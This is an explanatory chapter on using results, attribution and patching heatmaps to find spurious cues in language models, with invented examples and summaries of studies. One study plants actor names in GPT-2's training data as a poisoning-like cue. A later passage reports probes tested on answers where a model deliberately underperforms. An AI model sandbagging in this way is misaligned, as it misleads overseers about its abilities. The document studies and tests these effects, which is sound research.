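A *heatmap* uses colour to show the size of numbers, either in a grid or over the words of a text. Researchers looking for a spurious cue use the word for three kinds of picture. A *results heatmap* shows a model's accuracy under each combination of conditions. An *attribution heatmap* shows how much each token in a text contributed to the answer. A *patching heatmap* shows which activations inside the model carry the information the answer depends on.

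### Results heatmaps

Each cell of a results heatmap gives the percentage of right answers for one combination of conditions. Suppose a tester tries the complaints model with three prompt templates in all six shops and four tax offices, using a fresh sample of 200 messages for each cell. The tester asks whether the message is a complaint in template A, adds a definition of a complaint in template B, and asks the model to choose between two folders in template C.

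| | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Shop 2 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Shop 3 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Shop 4 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Shop 5 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Shop 6 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Tax office 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tax office 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Tax office 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tax office 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **59.6** | **59.6** | **59.6** |

In colour, the shops would form one solid block and the tax offices another, which the averages in the last row merge.

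The boundary between the blocks runs between rows, so the failures depend on the organisation. If the scoring program could not read the answers to template B, that column would have low scores throughout. To separate the effect of the keyword from that of other differences between the organisations, the tester next replaces the templates with agreeing and conflicting cases.

| | Agreeing cases | Conflicting cases |
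|---|---|---|
| Each shop | 100 (196 messages) | 0 (4 messages) |
| Each tax office | 100 (4 messages) | 0 (196 messages) |

Now the boundary runs between the columns, and both rows have the same accuracies, as the keyword rule predicts.

Like a histogram, a results heatmap can reveal a split only if the tester divides the data the right way. It can also make weak evidence look strong, because a score of 100% has the same colour whether it comes from four messages or 196. Printing the number of cases in each cell avoids this.

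In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) produced a grid of this kind for a real model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They planted an actor's name in 0.3% of the training reviews, with a "good" actor appearing only in positive reviews and a "bad" actor only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor's name. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four training runs.

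| | "Good" actor | Original actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative reviews | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

The average of the six cells is 71%, which looks like moderate skill. In the top left and bottom right cells, the name agrees with the right answer and raises accuracy. In the other two corners, it conflicts with the right answer and lowers accuracy by 30 to 36 points. Since nothing else in the review changed, the name must have caused the difference. But the model still responds to the rest of the review, or it would have got nearly all the conflicting cases wrong, as happened when Eshuijs and colleagues planted names in 1% of the training reviews.

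#### KnowledgeVIS

The cells of a results heatmap can also show the model's predictions. *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) presents a program for comparing how a model fills in the blank in different sentences. Each column of its heatmap is a sentence, each row is a word, and each cell shows the probability of that word in that sentence. Hatching marks words that were not among the model's top predictions for a sentence.

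Coscia and Endert turned two biomedical questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences and swapped key phrases in them. PubMedBERT, a model trained on biomedical articles, associated "long" with words such as "expensive", "dangerous" and "bad", and "short" with "safe", "convenient" and "simple", even when other phrases changed. The researchers worried that the model was focusing only on "short" and "long" and missing important syntax. Changing key phrases had little effect on SciBERT, a similar model trained on scientific papers, while changing the sentence's wording had more.

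This is a reason to suspect a spurious cue, but not a confirmed case. The heatmap shows probabilities without any right answers, and a long treatment may well be more expensive than a short one. PubMedBERT's predictions for two near-synonyms are more worrying, because the model should have treated the phrases alike. For "therapeutic anticoagulation" (treatment to prevent blood clots), its predictions included "ideal" and "standard". For "anticoagulation therapy", they included "costly" and "complex".

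KnowledgeVIS colours its heatmaps on a logarithmic scale by default, so the step from 0.1% to 1% looks as large as the step from 10% to 100%. Coscia and Endert say this scale tends to make patterns more prominent but can be misleading.

### Attribution heatmaps

An attribution heatmap shades each token in a single text by its estimated contribution to the answer. The simplest estimate comes from removing the token. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score for an answer to text *x*, such as the log-odds of "complaint". The *deletion score* of token *i* is

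*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without token *i*).

A token's score is positive if it pushed the model towards the answer and negative if it pushed the model away. Removing a token can produce a text unlike anything the model saw in training. As *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many implementations therefore replace the token with a neutral one, which also keeps the text the same length.

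Suppose the complaints model misclassifies the thank-you message from the "refund" grid as a complaint, with log-odds of 4.0, or a probability of about 98%. The tester removes one word at a time and records the new log-odds. All the numbers are invented.

| Word removed | Log-odds without it | Deletion score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank | 4.2 | −0.2 | −3% |
| you | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
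| for | 3.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| the | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| quick | 4.1 | −0.1 | −1% |
| refund | −3.5 | 7.5 | 95% |

The last column divides each score by the sum of the absolute values of all the scores, which is 7.9. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) scales scores this way to make texts and methods with different ranges comparable. In the heatmap, "refund" would be dark and everything else nearly white. Without that word, the probability of "complaint" falls to about 3%.

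A conflicting case like this one is the best place to look, because the word "refund" in the thank-you message does not justify the answer. In "The kettle arrived broken. I want a refund.", a high score for "refund" would be harder to interpret, since asking for money back is part of how this customer complains.

The score can also miss a cue that appears twice. If the message said "Thank you for the refund, the quickest refund ever", removing either "refund" would leave the other in place. Both words could then have scores near zero, even though the model depends on them.

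#### Gradient-based scores

Deletion requires one extra run of the model for every token, so a text of 10,000 tokens needs 10,001 runs. Gradient-based methods usually need much less computation. A model represents each input token as a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The *gradient* of the score measures how fast *f* would change if each of these numbers changed slightly, and it can be computed for all the tokens at once.

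The simplest methods use the size of the gradient, or multiply the gradient by the embedding to estimate a token's contribution. *GrAInS* (2025) points out that raw gradients can be unstable and can suffer from *saturation*. This happens when a token has already had its full effect, so a small change to it makes little difference and the gradient is close to zero.

Suppose *s* measures how much of the word "refund" is present, from 0 for a neutral token to 1 for the full word, and that the word adds 7.5(2*s* − *s*²) to the log-odds. At *s* = 1 it adds 7.5, as in the table, but the slope, 15(1 − *s*), is zero. A heatmap of raw gradients would therefore leave "refund" white even though it is the decisive word.

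*Integrated gradients* avoid this by averaging the slope along the way from a neutral text to the real one. If *e* is the token's embedding and *e*⁰ the neutral embedding, the score is

(*e* − *e*⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*⁰ + α(*x* − *x*⁰))/∂*e* dα,

where *x*⁰ is the neutral text and α runs from 0 to 1. An embedding contains many numbers, so the method calculates this for each one and adds the results. In the example, the slope falls steadily from 15 to 0, so its average is 7.5, which is the word's full contribution. Programs approximate the average with a limited number of steps. With slopes at α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the estimate is (13.125 + 9.375 + 5.625 + 1.875)/4 = 7.5.

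Another method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of several slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise. Integrated gradients gave the most reliable scores among the gradient methods compared in *GrAInS*.

#### From heatmap to failure

In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) used attribution scores to decide which words to change when testing a model. They fine-tuned four small models to classify film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. Another language model rewrote or removed influential words, or inserted distracting ones, and automatic checks rejected versions whose meaning or fluency had changed too much. Among the versions that passed, choosing words by attribution found 2.3 times as many failures as simpler methods did. The failures suggested that the models relied too much on names and formatting.

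A word with a high attribution score is not necessarily a spurious cue. In one of Chen and Besenk's illustrations, the most influential word in a film review is "superb", which ought to influence the answer. Their automatic checks are also imperfect. Another illustration changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Many readers would say that this changes the sentiment, so a model that changes its answer after such an edit may be right.

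### Patching heatmaps

An attribution heatmap treats the model as a single step from text to answer. *Activation patching* looks inside by copying activations from one run of the model into another. In the version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, there are three runs:

1. In the *clean* run, the model reads a text that produces the behaviour under study, and the researcher saves its activations.
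2. In the *corrupted* run, the model reads a similar text that does not produce the behaviour.
3. In the *patched* run, the model reads the corrupted text again, but the researcher replaces the activations at one place with those from the clean run.

If the behaviour returns in the patched run, the copied activations must have carried information that matters for it. To measure this, researchers often use *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The *logit difference* is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, and the recovered fraction is

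(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A value of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the behaviour. Negative values mean that the copied activations weakened the behaviour. Values above 1 are also possible.

Suppose the clean text is "Thank you for the quick refund." and the corrupted one is "Thank you for the quick reply." The logit of "complaint" minus the logit of "other" is 3.0 for the first text and −3.0 for the second. The clean run gives the wrong answer here, because the tester wants to know what makes the model say "complaint". Copying the layer-6 activations at the token "refund" into the other run raises the difference from −3.0 to 2.4. The recovered fraction is

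(2.4 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 5.4 / 6.0 = 0.90.

Repeating this for every layer and token position fills in the heatmap. Three rows of it might look like this:

| | "Thank you for the quick" | "refund" | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Layer 6 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Layer 10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

The first column is zero because the model processes text from left to right, which makes its activations for the opening words the same in both runs. In the early layers, the information that leads to "complaint" is at the word "refund". By layer 10, most of it has moved to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A spurious cue appears in a patching heatmap as a trail like this one, from the keyword to the answer.

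A model that followed the complaint rule would answer "other" to both texts. The clean and corrupted logit differences would then be nearly equal, and the fraction would have a denominator close to zero. The tester therefore has to check that changing the keyword changes the answer before making the heatmap. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) kept only pairs of texts whose logit differences were more than 0.5 apart. They were studying why models miscount letters in words, and negative values helped them find late components that suppress the right count after earlier layers have encoded it.

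#### Tracing the actors' names

Eshuijs and colleagues used a related method, *path patching*, to find out how GPT-2 processed the planted names. Path patching also controls which later parts of the model receive the copied activations. The rows of their heatmap were layers, and the columns were *attention heads*, components that move information from one token position to another. Head 2 in layer 11 clearly had the largest effect, and two heads in layer 10 had smaller effects. The head in layer 11 attended more to the planted names than to random ones, and its output pushed the model towards a label.

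The researchers then traced the information back to an early component that processes each token separately. This component seems to retrieve what the model has learned about the name, and the attention heads pass that information on to the final answer.

To test this explanation, they replaced the "bad" actor's name with a random one and patched in only the "bad" name's activations along this route. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with the random name and 63.5% with the "bad" actor's. Patching lowered the random-name accuracy to 72.1%, which the researchers count as 57% of the name's effect. On negative reviews, patching reproduced 69% of the effect. The route is therefore a major part of how the model used the names, but other routes must carry a good deal of the effect.

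### An audit of GPT-2 small

A results heatmap can show where a model fails, and the model's activations may suggest why. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tried to connect failures to activations in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model. They used *indirect object identification*, a task researchers often use to study this model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

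The researchers generated 300 prompts from four sentence templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of them right. Its accuracy on each template was within about 4 percentage points of that, so a heatmap of the results with one row per template would have looked uniform.

Sorting the prompts by object gave a very different result. When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts (93.3%). With the other seven objects, it failed on 19 of 255 (7.5%), and none of them had a failure rate above 16.2%. Changing one phrase that is irrelevant to the right answer therefore changed accuracy by more than 85 points. The researchers had not designed the test to find this and noticed it only during analysis.

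As with the shops and tax offices, the average depends on the mix of prompts. If 30 of the prompts had mentioned the keys instead of 45, average accuracy would have been about 84%. Across five sets of prompts, each generated with a different random seed, average accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, so the effect was not limited to the first set.

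#### Looking for the cause inside the model

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 24,576 features in layer 8 and found that 146 differed significantly between failed and successful prompts. The largest difference was in feature 17,491, which was about 56 times as active on failed prompts. Its automatically generated description was "cryptographic keys".

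This suggested an appealing explanation, in which the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. The researchers tested it in three ways, and the results did not support it:

- **Removing the feature.** They subtracted the feature's contribution from the layer's activations on the 45 "keys" prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is one right answer fewer.
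- **Predicting failure without the feature.** They measured how well a classifier could separate failed from successful prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 100 most informative features scored 0.927, and the raw activations scored 0.929.
- **Repeating the analysis.** Feature 17,491 came first in only one of the five sets of prompts.

A simpler interpretation is that the feature detects the word "keys". It was active on 42 failed prompts and three successful ones, which are exactly the numbers of failed and successful "keys" prompts. On its own, it predicted failure with a score of 0.839, and a program that only checked whether the prompt contained "keys" would score about 0.84. For predicting failure, the feature seems to add little to what anyone could learn by reading the prompt.

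Most of the other differences probably came from the same word. Leaving out the "keys" prompts reduced the number of significant features from 146 to 5. But only 19 failures remained, so the analysis was also less able to detect real differences.

#### Limits of the audit

The audit covers one small model, one layer and one task. Removing a single feature doesn't rule out a cause in an earlier layer or one spread over several features. One person interpreted the features, relying on descriptions that other language models had written.

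The scoring counted any word other than the right name as a failure. A model that wrote the wrong name, "John", would fail in the same way as one that continued "gave the keys to" with "the", which is ordinary English, though these would be very different faults. The researchers released the model's predictions, so others can check which was more common.

The audit also does not show that "the keys" is a spurious cue in the strict sense, because nothing indicates that the phrase accompanied a particular answer in training. It is good evidence that an average can hide a setting where a model almost always fails, and it gives a reason not to accept an explanation just because an internal feature has a suggestive name.

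### When an averaged internal map hides a split

Researchers usually average patching heatmaps over many prompts, and the average can mislead just as an average accuracy can. Suppose one attention head in the complaints model responds to "refund" and another responds to the rest of the message. On half of the messages, patching the first head recovers 0.9 of the behaviour and patching the second recovers none. On the other half, the reverse is true. Both heads score 0.45 in the averaged heatmap, which wrongly suggests that the model always combines the two sources of information.

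Other ways of averaging have problems of their own. Datta and colleagues weight each score by its size, so that many small values do not drown out a few large ones:

Σ|*s*|*s* / Σ|*s*|.

For scores of 0.9 and 0, this gives 0.81/0.9 = 0.9. Both heads would then appear essential on every message. If a head scored 0.9 on half of the messages and −0.9 on the other half, both kinds of average would be zero, so the head would seem to play no part.

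#### Prompt-specific circuits

A *circuit* is the set of components and connections that a model uses to produce a particular behaviour. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one for the whole task. Its method, ACC++, starts from the attention heads and other components that directly affect the answer, then works backwards to find which earlier components made each head attend where it did and what information they sent.

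The task was the same as in the GPT-2 audit, with two name orders and 15 wordings. In one order, the recipient of the object comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", which should continue with "Justin". In the other, the recipient comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", which should continue with "Kelly".

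The researchers compared every pair of circuits using the *Jaccard distance*, which is 1 minus the fraction of the pair's distinct connections that both circuits share. Two circuits with 150 connections each, 100 of them shared, have 200 distinct connections, so their distance is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5. In a heatmap of these distances, with similar prompts next to each other, groups of similar circuits appear as blocks along the diagonal.

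The heatmap for GPT-2 small had two clear blocks, one for each order of names, and the wording made little difference. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had a larger number of small blocks that followed the wording. Which prompts can safely share an average therefore depends on the model, so a tester cannot assume that a split found in one model applies to another.

Some components were common to both groups in GPT-2. Head 9 in layer 9, for example, copies the right name to the answer whichever order the names are in. But the signals that determine where it attends point in partly opposite directions in the two groups, so averaging them would cancel part of both. An average of only the head's importance would not show that the head was responding to different signals.

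When the recipient came second, the head responded to a signal that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling described as "second item in a parallel pair". A model with only this rule would always choose the second name and be wrong whenever the recipient came first. GPT-2 avoids this mistake by using more general signals about sentence structure in those cases. The researchers traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so accuracy was 100% in both groups. A model can therefore use different signals for two groups of prompts while answering both correctly.

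The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the groups. One language model wrote the descriptions and another judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the researchers' test of whether a description fitted. The figure was 50% for Pythia-160M and 31% for the larger Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also depends on a threshold that the researchers set by a rule of thumb.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a similar split using a different method. Wu and colleagues traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits within each group shared many connections, but circuits from different groups shared almost none. The researchers conclude that averaging over many templates does not reveal a single circuit for the task,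 although earlier studies had assumed it did. They also point out that nobody can test every possible template, so a circuit found with some templates may be a poor guide to how the model handles others.

#### A good score for a mixed circuit

Researchers normally check a circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that a mixture of two mechanisms can pass this check. The paper's *faithfulness* score has the same form as the recovered fraction, with 1 for a circuit that fully reproduces the model's behaviour and 0 for one that reproduces none of it.

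They mixed equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They then averaged each connection's importance over all the prompts and kept the top 5% of connections. The table gives the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Tested on addition | Tested on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
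| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks work badly on each other's prompts, so the model must handle the tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixture scores well on both. Of its connections, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the boxes circuit and 28% with both. It is therefore mostly a combination of the two circuits, which its high scores do not show.

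Rai and colleagues also looked for splits within single tasks by varying the wording, complexity or subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in seven pairs neither did.

The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret because one circuit may contain the other. The clearest evidence of separate mechanisms comes from the seven pairs that failed both ways, but even their circuits shared many connections. The splits were therefore much less complete than the one Wu and colleagues found. One reason may be that Rai and colleagues averaged over 600 prompts before comparing circuits, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts.

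Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before averaging. Their method calculates the importance of each connection for every prompt separately, groups prompts with similar patterns and finds one circuit for each group. The user does not have to specify in advance how the prompts differ. The researchers treat the resulting groups as hypotheses, because prompts can have similar patterns for reasons other than a shared mechanism. For the complaints model, a tester could check whether the groups correspond to messages with and without "refund", and whether the model's errors occur on messages where the keyword conflicts with the right answer.

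## When does a heatmap mislead, and what confirms the diagnosis?

An attribution heatmap can miss a cue that the model uses or highlight a feature that the model ignores. To measure either error, researchers need models whose cues they already know. The best-known test of this kind used images.

### Planted cues in images

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models on data with planted cues. One task was to judge a child's stage of bone development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers added a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, children before puberty.

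The researchers confirmed that a model relied on its cue before they made any heatmaps. They added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many answers switched to the class that the cue had accompanied. A model counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and every class.

The researchers then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical and anything above 0.75 is high. Four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag in the hand X-rays, so their heatmaps did highlight it, but none reliably revealed the blur.

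The false alarms are more worrying. When a normal model read X-rays with the tag, its heatmaps still resembled the ideal one, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61. In a dog-breed task, the scores were between 0.73 and 0.81. A tester who sees the tag highlighted in a heatmap therefore can't conclude that the model uses it.

In a study of how heatmaps affect judgement, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a model before. Participants who knew nothing about possible cues gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without any explanation and 3 with heatmaps, so the heatmaps made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Those who had been warned about possible cues also gave it a 3 with heatmaps.

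The median fell to 2 only in the group that had the warning and used a different tool, TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept the user names.

### Cues that nobody suspects

TCAV requires the user to name the cue first, and a heatmap is similarly limited because it covers one input at a time and can't highlight a cue that input doesn't contain. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by comparing faulty and normal models on images without the tag. For three of the four methods, the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar, with scores between 0.32 and 0.42. But a tester usually has no normal model for comparison, and a difference between two heatmaps would not reveal that the cause was a tag absent from the images.

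Rare cues are easy to miss in a small sample of heatmaps. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment, 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, so a tester who made heatmaps for 50 random training reviews would have only a 14% chance of seeing even one such name.

A tester may also see the cue and think nothing of it, as with a dark "refund" in a genuine complaint.

Blur has counterparts in text, such as length, tone and the sentence patterns that Shaib and colleagues studied. No single word carries these cues, so a heatmap might colour the whole message faintly, or highlight a few words that happen to contribute slightly more than the rest.

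Researchers disagree about how far these problems extend. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of these methods may be effective.

### Heatmaps of language models

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) applied a similar test to text classifiers by planting words as cues. It compared several configurations of the four most popular attribution methods. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed as inferior were better at finding the planted words than the recommended ones, so a tester can't rely on a method's reputation. Eshuijs and colleagues add that such tests had covered only extreme cues, so they built a dataset with milder ones.

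*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) still objects that attribution methods based on gradients or attention have failed basic sanity checks and lack causal evidence that the highlighted text matters.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried heatmaps on mistakes that newer language models make in ordinary benchmarks. Most of the mistakes came from small Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led toward the correct answer, then calculated how much each input token contributed to the difference between the two tokens' logits.

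This first step excluded most of the failures. The researchers found a suitable pair of tokens for roughly 196 of the 926, with the share ranging from 17% to 41% depending on the benchmark. The rest had no clear turning point or no single token that would have corrected the answer.

Within this selected group, most of the failures on tests of following instructions, writing code and acting as an agent were visible in the heatmap alone. Many failures in mathematics remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the contributions through the model's layers. In one of them, the model wrote the wrong digit after calculating a power, and no word in the prompt caused the error.

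The most common fault was too little weight on a relevant word. One prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model used a comma anyway. Its heatmap showed no sign that the word "commas" had made a comma less likely, while a larger model's heatmap did. Too much weight on an irrelevant token, which is closer to a spurious cue, was also common, especially in the coding and agent tasks.

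The people who judged whether a heatmap explained a failure already knew what the failure was, which makes it easier to find a plausible story in the colours. The researchers' masking experiment is better evidence. Hiding the most highly scored tokens, about two per prompt on average, was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token.

Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as lists of features, also have a mixed record. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, they have shown promise when data is scarce or corrupted, particularly when the cue is simple, but often fail on data unlike the training data.

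### Feature descriptions and averaged activations

Autoencoder features usually come with automatically generated descriptions, such as the "cryptographic keys" label in the GPT-2 audit. One language model writes the description from texts that activate the feature. Another model then scores the description, for example by using it to predict which other texts will activate the feature. Researchers use these scores to compare different kinds of autoencoder.

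van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores are stable enough for that purpose. They varied four choices that a researcher makes when scoring: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of each description. They also compared three types of autoencoder. The experiments covered two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scoring methods.

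For every scoring method and both models, the four choices together accounted for more of the variance than the type of autoencoder did. Four sources of variance are more likely to outweigh one, but sometimes a single choice was enough. With one method on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%.

The researchers measured the stability of individual scores with the *intraclass correlation*,

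ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within)).

Here σ²(between) is the variance from lasting differences between features, and σ²(within) is the variance of a single feature's score when conditions change. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor.

In the most stable method, a language model distinguishes texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. On Pythia-160M, the method's mean score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the scores of individual features moved up and down, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.15. With three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

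Some of the variation between collections may be legitimate, because a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. That does not explain the variation between two random draws from the same collection. The descriptions stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot, so the study gives more reason to doubt the scores than the descriptions. It also measured only whether the scores are consistent, and consistent scores can still be wrong.

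Probes involve similar choices. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained probes to detect deception in role-playing dialogues and tested them on answers in which a model deliberately underperforms. The researcher measured the probability that a probe ranks a deceptive answer above an honest one, so random ranking would score 0.5. The researcher also replaced each answer with a fixed sentence that kept only the chosen option.

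| Activations averaged over | Original answers | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Last four tokens | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The same replacement raised the score with one way of averaging and lowered it with the other, so anyone who publishes a probe's score should say which tokens went into the average.

The experiment doesn't show that format caused the poor results, or that either probe had learned to recognise deception. The final test used one small Llama model and one fixed sentence, which removed the reasoning along with the format. Each way of averaging also used a separately trained probe. In an earlier trial on a Gemma model, the fixed sentence made almost no difference when the researcher averaged the whole answer.

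### How to test a suspected cue

These weaknesses matter less if the tester uses a heatmap only to find candidates and then tests them by intervening. The GPT-2 audit followed this order, and removing the suspicious feature failed to restore the model's accuracy. For a cue in the text, the intervention is a *counterfactual edit*, which alters the suspected cue and leaves the right answer as it was. The complaints model needs the following steps:

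1. **State the prediction.** Before editing anything, the tester writes down that "refund" will push the model towards "complaint" whatever the rest of the message says.
2. **Delete the keyword.** The tester removes "refund" from complaints and from other messages, and repairs the grammar where necessary.
3. **Insert it where it does not belong.** The tester adds "refund" to messages that lack it, in a way that doesn't turn an enquiry into a complaint.
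4. **Replace it with a synonym.** "Reimbursement" keeps the meaning and changes the word.
5. **Check the right answer.** People who can't see the model's answers label the edited messages, and the tester discards any whose label has changed.
6. **Make control edits.** The tester changes an unrelated word in the same messages in the same way.
7. **Report every cell of the grid.** The results for complaints and other messages, with and without the keyword, stay separate.

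The synonym tests whether the model responds to the word "refund" itself or to any mention of getting money back. Both cues are spurious, since a customer can mention a repayment without complaining, but correcting them takes different conflicting cases in the training data. The right answer to every message in the table below is "other".

| Message | Model that follows the word | Model that follows the subject |
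|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for the quick refund." | complaint | complaint |
| Deletion: "Thank you for being so quick." | other | other |
| Synonym: "Thank you for the quick reimbursement." | other | complaint |
| "What time do you open on Sunday?" | other | other |
| Insertion: "What time do you open on Sunday? I have a refund to collect." | complaint | complaint |

Deletion and insertion expose both models, but only the synonym separates them.

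Control edits are necessary because some models change their answers after almost any edit. If replacing "refund" changes 90 answers out of 100 and replacing another noun changes only 4, the keyword is responsible. If each edit changes 40, the model is fragile and the test has not identified a cue.

#### Why every cell matters

An average can also hide the result of this test. Suppose the tester edits 100 messages from each cell of the "refund" grid and the model follows the keyword rule perfectly. The table gives percentages before and after the edit.

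| Original messages | Edit | Accuracy | Answers of "complaint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints with "refund" | Delete it | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Other messages with "refund" | Delete it | 0 → 100 | 100 → 0 |
| Complaints without "refund" | Insert it | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Other messages without "refund" | Insert it | 100 → 0 | 0 → 100 |

Average accuracy is 50% both before and after the edits, although every answer has changed. The values in the last column also cancel out if the tester combines deletions with insertions. But within each type of edit, the share of "complaint" answers moves in the same direction for complaints and other messages, as predicted in step 1.

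Real models usually rely on a cue only partly, so few answers may change. The tester can then record how much the probability of "complaint" changes within each pair of messages, which also captures smaller effects.

#### Edits that break the text

A careless edit can cause a failure unrelated to the suspected cue. When Chen and Besenk deleted the word with the highest attribution score from film reviews, the answer of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, changed for 17.6% of the edited reviews. Only 1.7% of the edited reviews changed the answer and also passed automatic checks of meaning and fluency.

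Human raters confirmed the problem, accepting 74.1% of the edits in which a language model had removed or softened the word but only 19.3% of the plain deletions. Most plain deletions kept the right answer, and raters more often complained that the result no longer read naturally. They accepted only 8.6% of the edits that inserted words at random positions.

The same experiments show that the heatmap itself may contribute little. The comparison behind their 2.3-fold gain over simpler methods also changed how the edits were made, and most of the gain came from better editing. In a fairer comparison, a language model made the edits in both conditions, on film reviews, news stories and software issue reports. Averaged over these tasks and the four models, choosing words by attribution produced verified failures in 4.63% of cases, compared with 3.91% when words were chosen at random. For insertions,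 the figures were 2.76% and 2.67%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### UNMASK

A tester with hundreds of possible cues can't write all these edits by hand. UNMASK, the program that Ravuru and Srivastava used to compare BERT and RoBERTa, automates the procedure from the first suspicion to the causal check:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that the task should not depend on. It writes each one as an executable rule, such as "true if the message contains 'refund'".
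2. **Count.** The program runs every rule on the data and keeps those that are associated with a label. An association has to appear in one part of the data and again in another part that played no role in finding it.
3. **Screen.** It checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The rule confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the right answer is the same. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
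5. **Measure.** For each pair of texts, the program calculates

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text).

A cue counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the average probability of its label by more than a small threshold and the drop is statistically significant.

On natural language inference, the first two steps produced ten candidates. They included several forms of word overlap associated with entailment, and negation associated with contradiction. The causal check confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs.

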